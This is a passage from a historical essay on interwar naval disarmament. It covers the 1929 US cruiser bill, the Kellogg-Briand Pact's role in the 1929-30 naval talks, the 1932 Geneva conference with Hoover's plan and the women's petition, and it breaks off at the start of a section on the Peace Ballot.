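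Most senators saw no need to choose between a peace pact and fifteen cruisers, and both were popular enough to pass. The Senate had acted similarly in 1921, when it voted unanimously for a naval conference and comfortably for a larger navy.

### Why the campaign failed in 1929

Detzer blamed the defeat partly on the peace movement. In a report to the WILPF's international body, she wrote that the groups had built effective coalitions until they began to disagree over tactics. The League of Nations Non-Partisan Association had lost its president and seemed to have no direction. The churches had put their energy into the pact and had too little time to organise against the cruisers. She also blamed shipbuilders who needed contracts and supporters of a big navy who exploited the Anglo-French compromise.

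Fanning thinks Detzer underestimated how much that compromise and the failure at Geneva affected Coolidge, Kellogg and the leaders of Congress. There is good evidence that the failure at Geneva had an influence. Charles Abernathy, a congressman from North Carolina, said that before the conference failed he would have voted against new ships. Allen Treadway of Massachusetts said that if other countries would not accept American proposals, the United States was practically forced to keep up with their building.

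The Anglo-French compromise is a less convincing explanation for the bill's passage, because the House had passed the bill by a huge margin in March 1928, four months before anyone in Congress had heard of the compromise. The bill was probably going to pass anyway. But the compromise angered people, and it may have increased the Senate majority and made senators less willing to accept nine cruisers. Kellogg called passing the bill the "best answer" to it, and Laura Puffer Morgan, an NCPW lobbyist, admitted privately that it had made the navy's case "infinitely stronger".

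The age of the fleet mattered too. By Coolidge's count, the navy had 22 old cruisers, all but five of them already out of commission, and 18 modern ones built or under construction. A senator could therefore describe the bill as replacing worn-out ships, and the peace groups could not easily reply without arguing that the country needed hardly any cruisers.

The bill passed by 68 to 12, so about 28 senators would have had to change sides to defeat it. Better co-ordination among the peace groups is unlikely to have achieved that. Their divisions may have mattered more to the attempt to limit the programme to nine cruisers. The Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Bill* (1928) reported in late December that many senators who did not oppose all building might vote for a smaller number. A similarly limited aim had succeeded in the House a year earlier, but the campaigners' allies in the Senate spent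 much of the winter fighting over which measure should come first.

In a last effort, the NCPW held a conference in Washington that included the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, and Libby brought in Jeannette Rankin, a pacifist and former congresswoman. Detzer urged the British section of the WILPF to take a stand against cruisers, but it did little. Its head, Kathleen Courtney, explained that her members demanded the greatest possible reduction and did not take up technical matters like tonnage and guns.

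### Did the cruisers make agreement harder?

Britain cut its own cruiser plans while Congress debated the American programme, although campaigners had warned that new ships would make other countries suspicious and start a race. In January 1928, while the House committee was still discussing 71 ships, the British government dropped a cruiser from its plans for the coming year. In February 1929, as the Senate prepared to vote, ministers decided to postpone two more. Papers Past's *Cruiser Bill Passed* carries a report that they delayed the announcement until after the vote so as not to seem to be influencing it. They hoped to correct the impression that Britain was racing the United States. The American programme was not the only reason for these cuts, because the British also wanted to save money.

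The authorised cruisers gave American negotiators something to trade, which Kellogg had lacked in 1927. The United States had eight heavy cruisers under construction, and the bill added fifteen, for a total of 23. The London treaty of 1930 allowed it at most eighteen, so it gave up at least five ships that Congress had approved. The bill made this easy by allowing the president to suspend building if the powers reached an agreement.

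The peace groups' defeat in 1929 may have helped to produce the treaty they wanted. If they had stopped the bill completely, the Americans would have gone to London with eight heavy cruisers built or building and much less to offer. Britain's new Labour government wanted a treaty and might still have agreed to one, but it would have had less reason to make concessions.

The peace groups' earlier success may also have helped. With 25 new cruisers, the United States would have had 33 authorised and would have had to give up 15 to get down to 18. American admirals and their allies in the Senate would have fought that much harder than the loss of five. In February 1928 Bridgeman, the British navy minister, remarked that the American programme had come down almost to what Britain had proposed at Geneva, according to Papers Past's *American Navy*. He was exaggerating, since the two governments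 still disagreed about the size of the ships and their guns, but they had much less to settle with 15 new American cruisers than they would have had with 25.

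## What did the Kellogg–Briand Pact contribute to the naval talks of 1929–30?

The pact gave American and British leaders a public reason for a naval agreement they already wanted. In October 1929 President Hoover and Prime Minister MacDonald cited it as grounds for ending their naval rivalry. But the bargaining over cruisers hardly depended on it, and their predecessors had signed the same pact without reaching a naval agreement.

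### From a promise to France to a treaty for everyone

Salmon Levinson, a Chicago lawyer, had argued since 1918 that war was a legal institution, as duelling had once been, and that governments should make it a crime. He called this the "outlawry of war". In the spring of 1927 James Shotwell, of the Carnegie Endowment, took a narrower proposal to Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister. He suggested that France and the United States formally renounce war with each other.

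Briand needed American goodwill because France had not ratified an agreement on its war debts, and American congressmen were calling France "armed to the teeth" for staying away from the Geneva naval conference. He sent Washington a draft pact on 20 June 1927, the day the conference opened. Fanning thinks he chose the date to show his displeasure with the conference and to offer peace groups an alternative to naval disarmament. If so, the pact began partly as a substitute for naval agreements, though Hoover and MacDonald later used it to support one.

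Kellogg ignored the offer for as long as he could. Peace groups formed a joint committee to promote it, Jane Addams visited President Coolidge, and thirty thousand people signed an antiwar petition to him. Kellogg eventually proposed opening the treaty to all countries, which avoided what might have looked like an alliance with France. Nobody knows who gave him the idea. His officials distrusted public opinion, but Kellogg paid attention to it, having lost his Senate seat in 1922. Fifteen governments signed the treaty in Paris in August 1928.

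The pact contained two pledges, which Kellogg (1928) had explained to an American audience that June in *Renouncing War*. The signatories renounced war "as an instrument of national policy" in their relations with one another, and agreed that the settlement of their disputes "shall never be sought except by pacific means". A third article dealt with ratification. The pact set no limits on arms, and it included no penalties or duty to consult if a signatory broke it.

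Governments also made reservations, exempting self-defence, their obligations under the League Covenant and the Locarno treaties, and war against a country that violated the pact. Britain reserved freedom of action in unnamed regions it considered vital to its safety. The Senate approved the treaty by 85 votes to 1. A committee report interpreted the treaty as protecting the Monroe Doctrine but did not change its terms. Fanning incorrectly says the Senate attached amendments for this purpose.

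The pact gave no government a legal reason to scrap a ship. Navies already described their purpose as defence, and Britain might need its fleet to blockade a country that broke the League Covenant. Carrie Chapman Catt, who campaigned for the pact, said it would be "a poor dike with which to hold back the flood" unless the United States did more abroad.

### Gibson's speech at Geneva

Even before governments signed the pact, some people argued that it ought to lead to disarmament. In March 1928 a delegate told the League's Preparatory Commission that the country proposing the pact should, in sincerity and logic, support the disarmament plan under discussion, according to Gibson in *The Chief of the American Representation on the Preparatory Commission*. At that session the Americans joined in rejecting Litvinov's plan for complete disarmament. That November, three months after the signing,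 Coolidge called for a larger navy.

In April 1929 Gibson made a similar argument himself. Hoover had become president in March, and he and Gibson, an old friend, had prepared a new policy at the White House. *The President's News Conference* (Hoover, 1929) includes the text of Gibson's speech. Gibson said that the pact would help disarmament "by removing doubts and fears which in the past have constituted our principal obstacle", and that "if our solemn promise in the pact means anything", countries could not justify continuing to tax their people for war in peacetime. He said the United States would agree to any reduction, "however drastic", that restricted every type of warship.

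Much of Gibson's case did not rely on the pact. He argued that, even if there was a danger of war, a country's naval needs depend on the size of other navies, so all navies could shrink together without making any country less safe. He also appealed to taxpayers. When Hoover gave reporters background on the speech the next day, he talked about a new way of measuring ships, reducing fleets instead of merely limiting them, and parity with Britain. He did not mention the pact, but he was clarifying particular points and may have had no reason to.

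Britain's Conservative government, which had only weeks left in office, welcomed the speech. Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, said he agreed with Gibson about the pact's bearing on disarmament, according to a British Wireless report. The Spectator's *Fresh Hope for Naval Disarmament* predicted that people would remember the speech as the turning point in the Commission's work.

### The yardstick

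Gibson's most practical proposal was a formula for comparing the fighting value of different ships, which became known as the "yardstick". It might show that an American fleet of heavy cruisers and a larger British fleet of light ones were equally strong.

Hoover asked for a formula from Admiral Hilary Jones, the navy's expert on arms limitation. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, gives his answer:

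E = D × A × G

E is a ship's fighting value, D its displacement in tons, A an allowance for age and G an allowance for its guns. Jones assumed that a ship lost 2 per cent of its value each year. He valued a six-inch gun at 0.96 of an eight-inch gun, because crews could fire the six-inch gun faster and it was just as effective at normal battle ranges (Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*).

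In an invented example, country A has six new heavy cruisers of 10,000 tons each, worth 60,000 in all. Country B has ten-year-old light cruisers of 5,000 tons, each worth 5,000 × 0.8 × 0.96 = 3,840, so it needs about sixteen to match country A. If the negotiators count a six-inch gun as 0.75 instead of 0.96, each light cruiser is worth only 3,000, and country B may have twenty, four more than before.

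Britain, with its many small cruisers, stood to gain if the formula gave them a low value. MacDonald thought one large cruiser equalled two and a half to four and a half small ones, and he told the American ambassador, Charles Dawes, that large cruisers were "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft". Jones warned Hoover not to underestimate small cruisers.

Age caused another problem. If country B replaced its sixteen old cruisers with new ones of the same tonnage, their value would rise from 61,440 to 76,800. Jones said the yardstick was meant only for particular programmes at a particular time, which made it a poor basis for a treaty lasting several years.

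The General Board disliked the yardstick formula and used a different allowance for age. The Americans kept their values for the formula secret from the British. *Dawes’ Naval “Yardstick”* quotes Dawes as saying he would expect naval experts from several countries to fail to agree on a formula if they met to write one. By February 1930 both governments had given up on the yardstick, and the London treaty measured cruisers in ordinary tons.

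The yardstick still helped restart the talks, because it let Britain and America discuss unequal tonnages without giving up the word "parity". TIME reported that Hoover had devised it himself, but Braisted finds that Jones had suggested something like it at a State Department meeting in February 1929, while Coolidge was still president.

### How the cruiser gap closed

MacDonald began negotiating through Dawes almost as soon as he took office in June 1929. The main proposals were:

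| Date | British cruisers | American cruisers | Source of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July 1929 | 60 (15 heavy), about 376,000 tons | 38 (18 heavy) | MacDonald |
| Early September 1929 | 50 (15 heavy), 339,000 tons | 18 heavy, plus light cruisers | MacDonald |
| 11 September 1929 | 50 (15 heavy), 339,000 tons | 36 (21 heavy), about 315,500 tons | General Board, under pressure from Hoover |
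| 4 February 1930 | 50 (15 heavy), 339,000 tons | 18 heavy, plus more light cruisers | American delegation in London |

Britain made the largest concession. It had asked for seventy cruisers in 1927. The Admiralty reduced this to sixty soon after Labour won the election, and MacDonald lowered it to fifty in August 1929. Labour had campaigned for naval limitation as a way to reduce spending, and the navy's planners were coming to prefer smaller cruisers because they were cheaper.

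The remaining dispute was mainly about American heavy cruisers. The General Board wanted 23, counting all those built, under construction or authorised. MacDonald objected that Japan, at the 70 per cent ratio it wanted, would then be entitled to 16, one more than Britain. If the United States accepted 18, Japan could have 13, and might settle for 12.

Hoover summoned the board to the White House on 11 September. The board had reduced its request to 21 heavy cruisers and 58,500 tons of new light ones. It had not used the yardstick because it believed MacDonald had abandoned the idea. Hoover insisted on using it and had the board's secretary work out the figures. The calculation reduced the new light cruisers to four or five ships of 7,000 tons each, or 35,000 tons at most. The American claim fell by more than 23,000 tons because the yardstick gave the older British ships a lower value.

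The admirals and the president disagreed about what had happened. Stimson, the secretary of state, drafted a telegram saying the board accepted the figures as parity. The admirals said they had only confirmed the arithmetic. Officials pursued them back to their offices, and after eight in the evening the admirals agreed to an amended report. Stimson later remembered Jones calling the yardstick camouflage.

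The difference of three heavy cruisers, between 18 and 21, remained unresolved until the London Conference. There Hoover's chosen naval adviser, Admiral William Pratt, supported 18, partly because he believed the United States would never fight Britain. The navy's chief ship designer called the heavy cruiser an "artificial type" that sacrificed protection for speed and bigger guns. Jones argued for 21, but the American delegates chose 18 on 4 February 1930. Hoover cabled his approval the next day, overruling the board. All its members later testified against the treaty.

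The negotiators had reached these figures by arguing about guns, costs, trade routes and Japan. The pact had little to do with these arguments, but the two leaders emphasized it in public.

### The joint statement of October 1929

During the summer, MacDonald had asked that the two governments announce that the pact was a "vital and controlling factor" in their talks, and Hoover and Stimson broadly agreed. Hoover proclaimed the pact in force on 24 July, at a ceremony that the Australian Press Association's *Nations Outlaw Wars* describes. The same day, he postponed work on three cruisers, matching a British delay.

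MacDonald sailed to America in September without naval advisers and spent part of his visit at Hoover's camp on the Rapidan river in Virginia. In their joint statement, issued by the White House (1929), the two leaders gave the pact as a reason for their naval policy in several places:

- They resolved to treat it "as a positive obligation to direct national policy in accordance with its pledge".
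- Distrust based on fears that might have been justified before the pact "must now cease to influence national policy".
- "In view of the security afforded by the peace pact", they had ended competitive building "by agreeing to a parity of fleets, category by category".

The British invitation to the London Conference described the pact as the starting point of the talks. Britain's foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, issued the invitation, but Washington had supplied the text, as TIME's *Five Power Parley* noted.

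The statement was vague enough for an American columnist to write that the two countries had in effect agreed to pool their navies to keep the peace. Stimson (1929) replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, October 11, 1929* that nobody had suggested anything of the kind. In a fuller account carried in the Australian and N.Z. Press Association's *Pooled Navies*, he said the leaders were seeking moral rather than military influence and had based their discussions on the pact.

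Hoover and MacDonald left unsettled some questions that a real ban on war between their countries should have settled. Hoover wanted ships carrying food to be safe from seizure in wartime. MacDonald refused to discuss this because Britain might have to enforce a League blockade. Before the visit, the General Board was asked to confirm that British bases in the Western Hemisphere did not threaten the United States. It declined. More than two months after the pact had come into force, its officers still saw in the bases a "menace inherent in their position".

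### Did the pact change what leaders wanted?

There is little evidence that the Kellogg–Briand Pact contributed to the naval talks. In a letter written for MacDonald to read in September 1929, Hoover complained that it was illogical to build ships at "fabulous expense" while hoping to sink many of them six years later. But he had expressed similar views about disarmament to the British in 1927, when he was secretary of commerce and before the pact was signed. MacDonald had long supported disarmament too. After Congress passed the cruiser bill, he wrote to the American socialist Norman Thomas that he would not "lift a little finger" to restore parity if America packed the Atlantic with warships. He did not hold to this in office, but he plainly did not need the pact to make him less afraid of the American navy.

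The change of governments explains the timing better than the pact does. Coolidge and Stanley Baldwin's Conservatives made almost no progress on navies in the six months after the pact was signed in August 1928. With the same pact in place, Hoover and MacDonald settled most of their countries' naval differences in about three months.

The comparison is imperfect because the previous governments had already begun moving toward talks. By February 1929 Chamberlain was trying to improve relations with Washington, and Baldwin had decided that private talks were needed before another conference. Coolidge was ready to reopen discussions after the cruiser bill passed, but Kellogg preferred to leave them to the next administration. Tempers had cooled, and the bill had given the Americans something to trade. A Conservative government might have reached an agreement eventually. But Chamberlain thought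 the main problem was neutral rights at sea, and he seems unlikely to have persuaded the Admiralty to come down to fifty cruisers as quickly.

The pact still gave governments a way to defend parity in public, which was difficult when one country had 50 cruisers and the other 36. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) called parity a fiction, but said that this did not matter if governments honoured the pact. An American president could use the same argument against admirals who wanted three more cruisers, and a British prime minister could use it to defend giving up Britain's naval lead. The Nation's *The Kellogg-Briand Pact, Outlawing War, Goes Into Effect* predicted that the armed forces and their allies in Congress would fight any reduction, but said that Hoover could win public support if he made the issue clear. The pact helped him do this, and that was probably its main contribution.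 He and MacDonald would probably have reached much the same cruiser figures without it.

The French thought the pact a poor basis for a conference and preferred Article 8 of the League Covenant, which linked disarmament to security.

*The Internationalists* (2017), by Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, is the best-known modern defence of the pact. It argues more broadly that the pact began the change from a world in which countries could legally conquer territory to one in which they could not. Critics such as the political scientist Stephen Walt reply that nuclear weapons and nationalism, among other things, better explain the decline of conquest. The naval talks can't settle this dispute, because Hathaway and Shapiro do not claim that the pact changed behaviour immediately. Japan, which had signed the pact, invaded Manchuria in September 1931.

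One part of their argument bears directly on navies. Under the old law, a neutral country had to treat both sides in a war alike. If the pact made the aggressor a lawbreaker, neutrals no longer owed it equal treatment. America could then have tolerated a British blockade of an aggressor, removing the oldest source of conflict between the two navies. But when Hoover and MacDonald discussed neutral shipping in October 1929, they could not agree even about food shipments. The pact may have changed the law of neutrality later, but the two leaders had not yet accepted this consequence of it.

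### The dispute over a consultative pact

France wanted a promise of protection before it would limit its fleet. One possibility was a consultative pact, in which governments would promise only to confer if someone threatened the peace. The Kellogg–Briand Pact did not include this promise.

Britain was reluctant to guarantee French security because its navy would have to enforce any blockade, possibly against American merchant ships. An American promise to confer would have given Britain less reason to fear American opposition. Britain might then have promised France more, and France might have accepted a smaller navy.

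American peace groups took up the idea of a consultative pact in February 1930. Shotwell wrote to the New York Times that delegates in London had examined the ships in minute detail but neglected a consultative pact. With Catt, Libby, Dorothy Detzer of the WILPF and others, he signed a petition asking the delegates to make the Kellogg–Briand Pact the foundation of the conference again. The petition, which eventually had twelve hundred signatures, also opposed American plans for a new battleship and more cruisers. Detzer wrote to Hoover every day, "as though he were my mother", to protest against the American position on parity. A State Department official complained that he had to commandeer every typist in the pool to answer the letters her office generated.

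Stimson at first told the French that the United States would not agree to consult. After Briand left for Paris on 21 March, MacDonald telephoned Stimson at midnight in some agitation. Stimson then agreed, without informing Washington, to a limited promise of consultation, provided Britain gave France guarantees.

Hoover overruled him, fearing that Americans would think they were taking on a military burden and that the navy's allies in the Senate would use this to defeat the treaty. He also tried to quiet the campaigners. On 25 March he telephoned Thomas Lamont, a partner in the bank J.P. Morgan, and asked him to dissuade James McDonald of the Foreign Policy Association from issuing another public appeal. Lamont persuaded McDonald and his friends to wait. The State Department tried to stop the association from holding a protest meeting in New York, and the groups cancelled it. In London,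 Stimson restricted the press room to journalists who sent home daily reports, which shut out the NCPW, the Carnegie Endowment and other groups that had been using it.

Fanning thinks peace groups came closest to affecting policy at the conference at this point, because officials disagreed among themselves. The president's telephone call is good evidence that he took the groups seriously. But once Hoover and Stimson agreed, the groups gave way because they did not want to seem disloyal.

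Even if they had persuaded Hoover, France might not have signed the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The French had changed their minds several times about whether they needed a consultative pact, and by March they said it would not be enough without stronger assurances from Britain. MacDonald led a minority government and believed that most British voters opposed closer ties with France, and neither Shotwell's petition nor Detzer's letters could do much to change that.

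## Why did millions of signatures not produce a treaty in 1932?

The signers asked for disarmament in general, and governments could support that without agreeing on which ships, guns and soldiers to give up. When the World Disarmament Conference opened at Geneva in February 1932, campaigners brought it a petition from more than fifty countries. In June, President Hoover proposed cutting the world's arms by nearly a third. Neither led to a treaty, and historians disagree about how much the campaigners were to blame.

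### Counting the signatures

The WILPF started the petition in 1930 with other women's organisations, which together claimed about 45 million members. Arming All Sides' *Women take on the world disarmament conference* (2014) puts the number of signatures at six million, Clio Talks Back's *The women's peace petition at the World Disarmament Conference, Geneva, 1932* (2008) at eight million, and Davies at over twelve million.

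The best evidence for the number of signatures is a pamphlet by the organisers, the Disarmament Committee of the Women's International Organisations (1932). The committee reported presenting over eight million signatures, from men as well as women, on 6 February 1932. More kept arriving, and the total was "well over nine millions" by the time the pamphlet appeared. Davies's figure is presumably a later total, and the six million are the WILPF's own share. Nobody can recount the signatures because, according to LSE, the petition was probably lost in the Second World War.

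Britain supplied far more than its share. Fanning puts the British total at almost half a million in May 1931, and by January it had reached 2,120,000 (British Official Wireless' *Monster Petition*). Davies gives round totals for the other large countries, which look different once we allow for population:

| Country | Signatures | Per thousand people |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2.1 million | 46 |
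| Germany | 1 million | 15 |
| France | 500,000 | 12 |
| United States | 1 million | 8 |

A larger share of the French than of the Americans signed the petition, so the French total is poor evidence that disarmament was less popular in France. Davies nevertheless treats it as a sign that it was.

British campaigners also held more than 4,000 demonstrations in the year before the conference. Ramsay MacDonald, Stanley Baldwin and David Lloyd George all spoke at one in the Royal Albert Hall. Politicians who disagreed about much else could share a platform because the cause committed them to so little. In the United States, Dorothy Detzer of the WILPF helped organise a caravan of 150 cars that collected signatures on its way from California to the White House, where the Navy Band escorted it in.

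The conference gave the campaigners a session of their own on 6 February. A long line of women walked up the hall and added their petitions to a pile beside the platform. Mary Dingman, the president of the women's committee, told the delegates that behind each name was "a human being oppressed by a great fear". Lord Cecil, speaking for the League of Nations societies of 36 countries, was more specific. He wanted to abolish submarines, tanks, bombers and all warships over 10,000 tons (British Official Wireless' *Public Opinion*). The tonnage limit would have meant scrapping every battleship in the main fleets.

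### What Hoover proposed

The conference began with the Preparatory Commission's draft convention and spent the spring trying to decide which weapons were offensive. Its naval commission found this impossible. On 22 June, Hugh Gibson, the acting head of the American delegation, read out Hoover's plan. The text is in the League of Nations' *Declaration by Mr. Gibson (United States of America)* (1932):

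- **Land:** abolish tanks, chemical warfare and large mobile guns. Cut by a third all troops beyond a "police component", the number a country needed to keep order at home.
- **Air:** abolish bombers and prohibit all bombing from the air.
- **Sea:** cut battleships and submarines by a third, and aircraft carriers, cruisers and destroyers by a quarter. No country could keep more than 35,000 tons of submarines.

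Hoover based the police component on the armies that the peace treaties had allowed Germany and its allies. Germany had 100,000 soldiers for about 65 million people. At that rate, a country of 39 million would have a police component of 60,000. If its army had 300,000 soldiers, it would have to cut a third of the other 240,000, leaving 220,000. Countries with colonies could have a larger police component. The American army was already smaller than its police component, so the United States would not have had to cut any soldiers.

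The naval cuts applied to the tonnage that the treaties allowed, whether or not a country had built it. Gibson added that Britain and the United States would both calculate their cruiser cut from Britain's 339,000 tons. Their limits would have changed like this:

| Class (tons) | Britain, existing limit | United States, existing limit | Both, under Hoover's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 350,000 |
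| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 101,250 |
| Cruisers | 339,000 | 323,500 | 254,250 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 112,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 35,000 |
| Total | 1,201,700 | 1,186,200 | 853,000 |

On paper, Hoover's plan required nearly equal sacrifices, 348,700 tons from Britain and 333,200 from the United States, but its cruiser limits were a problem for Britain. Each country could have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers, and Britain had 146,800. If Britain kept them all, it would have only 107,450 tons left for the light cruisers it relied on to patrol its trade routes, 44 per cent less than the 192,200 tons it was allowed in 1930.

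The United States had about 70,500 tons of modern light cruisers, and fifteen heavy cruisers built, under construction or planned, which made up another 150,000 tons. It could have kept all of these and built 33,750 tons more. It would have given up three heavy cruisers that the London treaty allowed but it had not built.

Three days earlier, Washington had sent Gibson a draft with a 20 per cent cruiser cut and no reduction in heavy cruisers. Gibson had warned that this would be "highly unpalatable to the British", because the Americans would keep their right to build while Britain reduced a force it already thought too small. Under the final version, the Americans would give up the three heavy cruisers, but Britain would also have to make larger cuts.

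A British observer, quoted by Fanning, complained that Britain would have to cut nearly twice as much as the United States, whose treaty tonnage was largely "phantom vessels sailing on the seas of fancy". The complaint was fair about cruisers but not about the whole fleet. Gibson told the conference that his country would scrap over 300,000 tons of existing ships and give up the right to build another 50,000. He did not list the ships, but some would have been battleships, and many of the others were probably old wartime destroyers that the London treaty already required the United States to dispose of by the end of 1936.

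The White House was more open at home about what the country stood to gain. Hoover's *White House Statement on Instructions to the United States Delegation* (1932), issued the same day, said the plan would spare Americans a large part of the building programme they needed to reach treaty strength and save them about $2 billion over ten years.

### Why did Hoover propose it?

Hoover wanted to save money and had believed in disarmament for years, but this doesn't explain why he acted in June 1932. Fanning suggests two reasons for the timing. Hoover was running for re-election during a depression, and he may have wanted to draw attention away from the deadlock over war debts and reparations at a conference in Lausanne. The White House denied any connection with debts a day after the Italian ambassador had asked about one.

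American diplomatic papers show another reason. A memorandum of 25 May, summarised by the Office of the Historian, records that William Castle, the under secretary of state, thought Hoover's idea would keep the United States from looking like a mere obstructionist that only opposed other countries' proposals. Baldwin, by then a senior minister in MacDonald's coalition, had just suggested privately that the powers might abolish battleships. Secretary of State Stimson told the delegation in June that it could accept abolition "under no condition" (U.S. Department of State). A plan for fewer battleships gave the Americans an alternative to support.

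Hoover was also in a hurry. On 21 June Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, was upset that MacDonald would have no chance to discuss the plan with his Cabinet first. Hoover replied that he had to issue the plan at once or not at all. If Hoover had mainly wanted British agreement, he would probably have waited a few days, though he may have worried that the plan would leak.

Public opinion affected the plan's form as well as its timing. Gibson advised a straight one-third cut in every class of ship because its simplicity would "tremendously help in getting the popular support". Hoover used several simple fractions instead of a single figure. Voters could understand them easily, but they did not account for the differences between the British and American fleets that negotiators had spent three years working around.

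### The replies

The British government welcomed Hoover's principles but proposed something quite different. In the League of Nations' *Statement of Views of His Majesty's Government in the United Kingdom* (1932), it said that Britain's responsibilities were too scattered for it to manage with many fewer ships, and it proposed smaller ones instead. Future battleships would displace at most 22,000 tons instead of 35,000, and future cruisers 7,000 tons instead of 10,000. Britain also wanted to abolish submarines, and offered to cut destroyers by about a third if the others agreed.

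The British claimed that their plan would eventually remove 195,000 tons of capital ships, compared with 175,000 under Hoover's. Its fifteen ships of 22,000 tons each would total 330,000 tons, which is 195,000 less than the existing limit. But the reduction would come only as new ships replaced old ones, and the treaties allowed no new battleships before 1937.

On the telephone to Stimson, Gibson called the naval part "really dreadful" and its claim to match Hoover's reduction "rather humbug", because every country would have to rebuild its fleet to achieve it. Stimson's more basic objection, recorded in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Trans-Atlantic Telephone Conversation*, was that smaller ships could not sail as far and the American navy needed long range in the Pacific. Much the same dispute had wrecked the Geneva naval conference in 1927. Each government offered a large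 reduction that did not touch what its own navy valued most.

Japan's foreign, navy and war ministries all opposed Hoover's proposed naval cuts, which the Japanese press also condemned. Japan's delegates expected their government to feel that the cuts would hurt weaker navies more. In battleships, at least, the American lead would have shrunk from six ships (fifteen to nine) to four (ten to six). But Japan had occupied Manchuria and wanted a higher ratio in smaller ships, so a plan that kept the old ratios had little appeal to its government. By 1 July the American delegates suspected that Britain was seeking Japanese help against the naval part of the plan.

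Édouard Herriot, the new French prime minister, promised to study the plan seriously but repeated France's demand for international control of military forces. Hoover was asking France to cut its army and to accept 35,000 tons of submarines, though it had insisted on 90,000 at Washington. The French wanted more security in return. On 29 June Stimson told the delegation not to encourage the French to rely on any agreement to consult, and noted that the situation was much like that in London in 1930 (U.S. Department of State (1932)).

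Italy accepted Hoover's plan wholeheartedly, and several Latin American countries supported it. In July the delegates voted 41 to 2, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution that kept some connection with his proposals and allowed the conference to adjourn. Germany opposed the resolution and stayed away that autumn because the other powers had not recognised its claim to equal treatment. The naval powers meanwhile postponed their own talks. Germany returned in December, a month before Hitler became chancellor.

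### Did the campaigners cause the failure?

Davies thinks the disarmament movements were largely responsible for the failure. Because each national movement had fitted its demands to its own country's policy, ministers had to look enthusiastic about a convention but could not make the concessions it required. They responded with ambitious plans that other countries could not accept.

The best evidence for this comes from Alan Leeper, a British Foreign Office official, who wrote that governments offered these plans to avoid "being held responsible by world opinion for the breakdown of the conference". Simon complained privately in May 1932 that he wished there had been "more public education as to the methods of disarmament" and less eloquence about the ideal.

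The American papers support Davies on this point and show that governments thought about who would get the blame. Castle's worry about looking obstructionist resembles Leeper's remark. In April, Washington had told its delegates that American public opinion demanded as much from countries with large armies as from those with large navies. In other words, officials thought the American public mainly wanted concessions from Europe. In July, Gibson warned a German delegate that a German veto would make a bad impression on world opinion.

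After presenting the petition, the women's committee did agree on a single programme for all its members, but only by leaving out most of what the governments were arguing about. The committee supported disarmament with "equal rights and security for all nations", which Germans could read as a promise of equal arms and the French as a promise of protection. It asked governments to abolish offensive weapons without specifying whether these included battleships or submarines. It called for "effective collective action" against a country that broke the peace, but did not say whose ships or soldiers would take it. The committee admitted that the text might only partly satisfy each member.

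Davies contrasts the interwar campaigners with those in the 1990s who put their differences aside, promoted one policy and won a ban on landmines. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier movement, because the landmine treaty could go ahead without the United States, Russia and China, while a disarmament treaty in 1932 was worth little unless all the great powers joined.

A campaign that was more honest about the commitments a treaty required might also have attracted fewer people. To satisfy France, British and American campaigners would have had to ask their own countries to promise it help, or at least consultation. If MacDonald was right that British voters disliked closer ties with France, some of the two million people who signed in Britain might have refused to sign for a French guarantee. Davies is right that the public needed to know about these commitments, but he doesn't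 show that people would have accepted them.

### Was a treaty possible at all?

The case for blaming circumstances starts with Manchuria. The conference had to delay its opening ceremonies while the League Council held an emergency meeting about the fighting between Japan and China. Japan was unlikely to accept naval cuts while defending a conquest, and the Americans were less willing to give up battleships while they feared a wider war in the Pacific. Public pressure in Britain or the United States could do little about this. In Japan, censorship restricted the peace groups, and the largest, the League of Nations Association, published a defence of Japan's rights in Manchuria.

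Manchuria explains the failure on navies well, but not the failure to agree on French and German armies. The Depression doesn't explain the failure on armies well either. It made politics more bitter, but Davies points out that treasuries wanted to save money on arms. *Statement on the General Disarmament Conference* (Hoover, 1932) gave the economic burden as a reason for agreement.

Germany was the hardest problem, because it wanted the same rights as its neighbours and France feared what it would do with them. Davies argues that before January 1933 this also gave governments a reason to hurry, since many British, French and American policymakers thought reducing their own arms might keep Hitler out of power. He adds that Britain, France and the United States had settled their differences by October 1933, but by then it was too late. In May 1933 the new Roosevelt administration offered to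 consult other powers if someone threatened the peace, which Hoover had refused to promise. If Hoover had offered this in June 1932, France would have had more reason to negotiate, though it had already said in 1930 that consultation alone was not enough.

A treaty in 1932 was therefore unlikely but probably not impossible. The campaigners deserve some blame for not pressing the British and American governments harder on French security. They deserve less blame for the failure to limit navies, because Japan would probably have refused whatever the campaigners said.

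### What Davies's critics say

A review of Davies's book in the journal *Connections* accepts his research but objects to his "billiard-ball model" of influence, in which a campaign matters only if it knocks policy in a new direction. It also argues that he relies too much on the reasons policymakers gave for their decisions. The reviewer prefers Cecelia Lynch's approach in *Beyond Appeasement* (1999), which examines how peace movements developed different ideas of what security meant.

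Lynch's question is worth asking, but it is different from why there was no treaty in 1932. For that question, ministers' private accounts of their decisions are about the best evidence available. Duck of Minerva's *Book Review* (2011) praises Davies for studying a failed campaign, when most research looks at successes. Studying a failure makes his work more useful, because a researcher who looks only at successful campaigns can't tell which tactics made the difference.

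Davies also suggests an explanation that fits the naval evidence better than inconsistent campaigning does. He cites the political theorist Hedley Bull's argument that governments are more likely to agree on one type of weapon than on general disarmament. In 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan limited their cruisers without waiting for France. In 1932, Hoover insisted that no part of his plan could be separated from the rest, so a cut in American battleships depended on the size of the French army. He still held this position in October, when the Waikato Times' *Disarmament Plans* (1932) reported that he would reopen the naval treaties only if Europe substantially reduced its armies.

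## Did the Peace Ballot of 1934–35 change British policy?

The Peace Ballot changed what British ministers said about the League of Nations much more than what they did. Volunteers conducted the private poll door to door after the World Disarmament Conference had failed, and more than eleven and a half million people took part. It had little to do with navies, since its questions covered armaments in general and it came years after the main naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. But no other campaign of the period gave a government such detailed figures on what the public wanted, so the ballot is a good case for studying what ministers did with them.

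### From Ilford to the whole country

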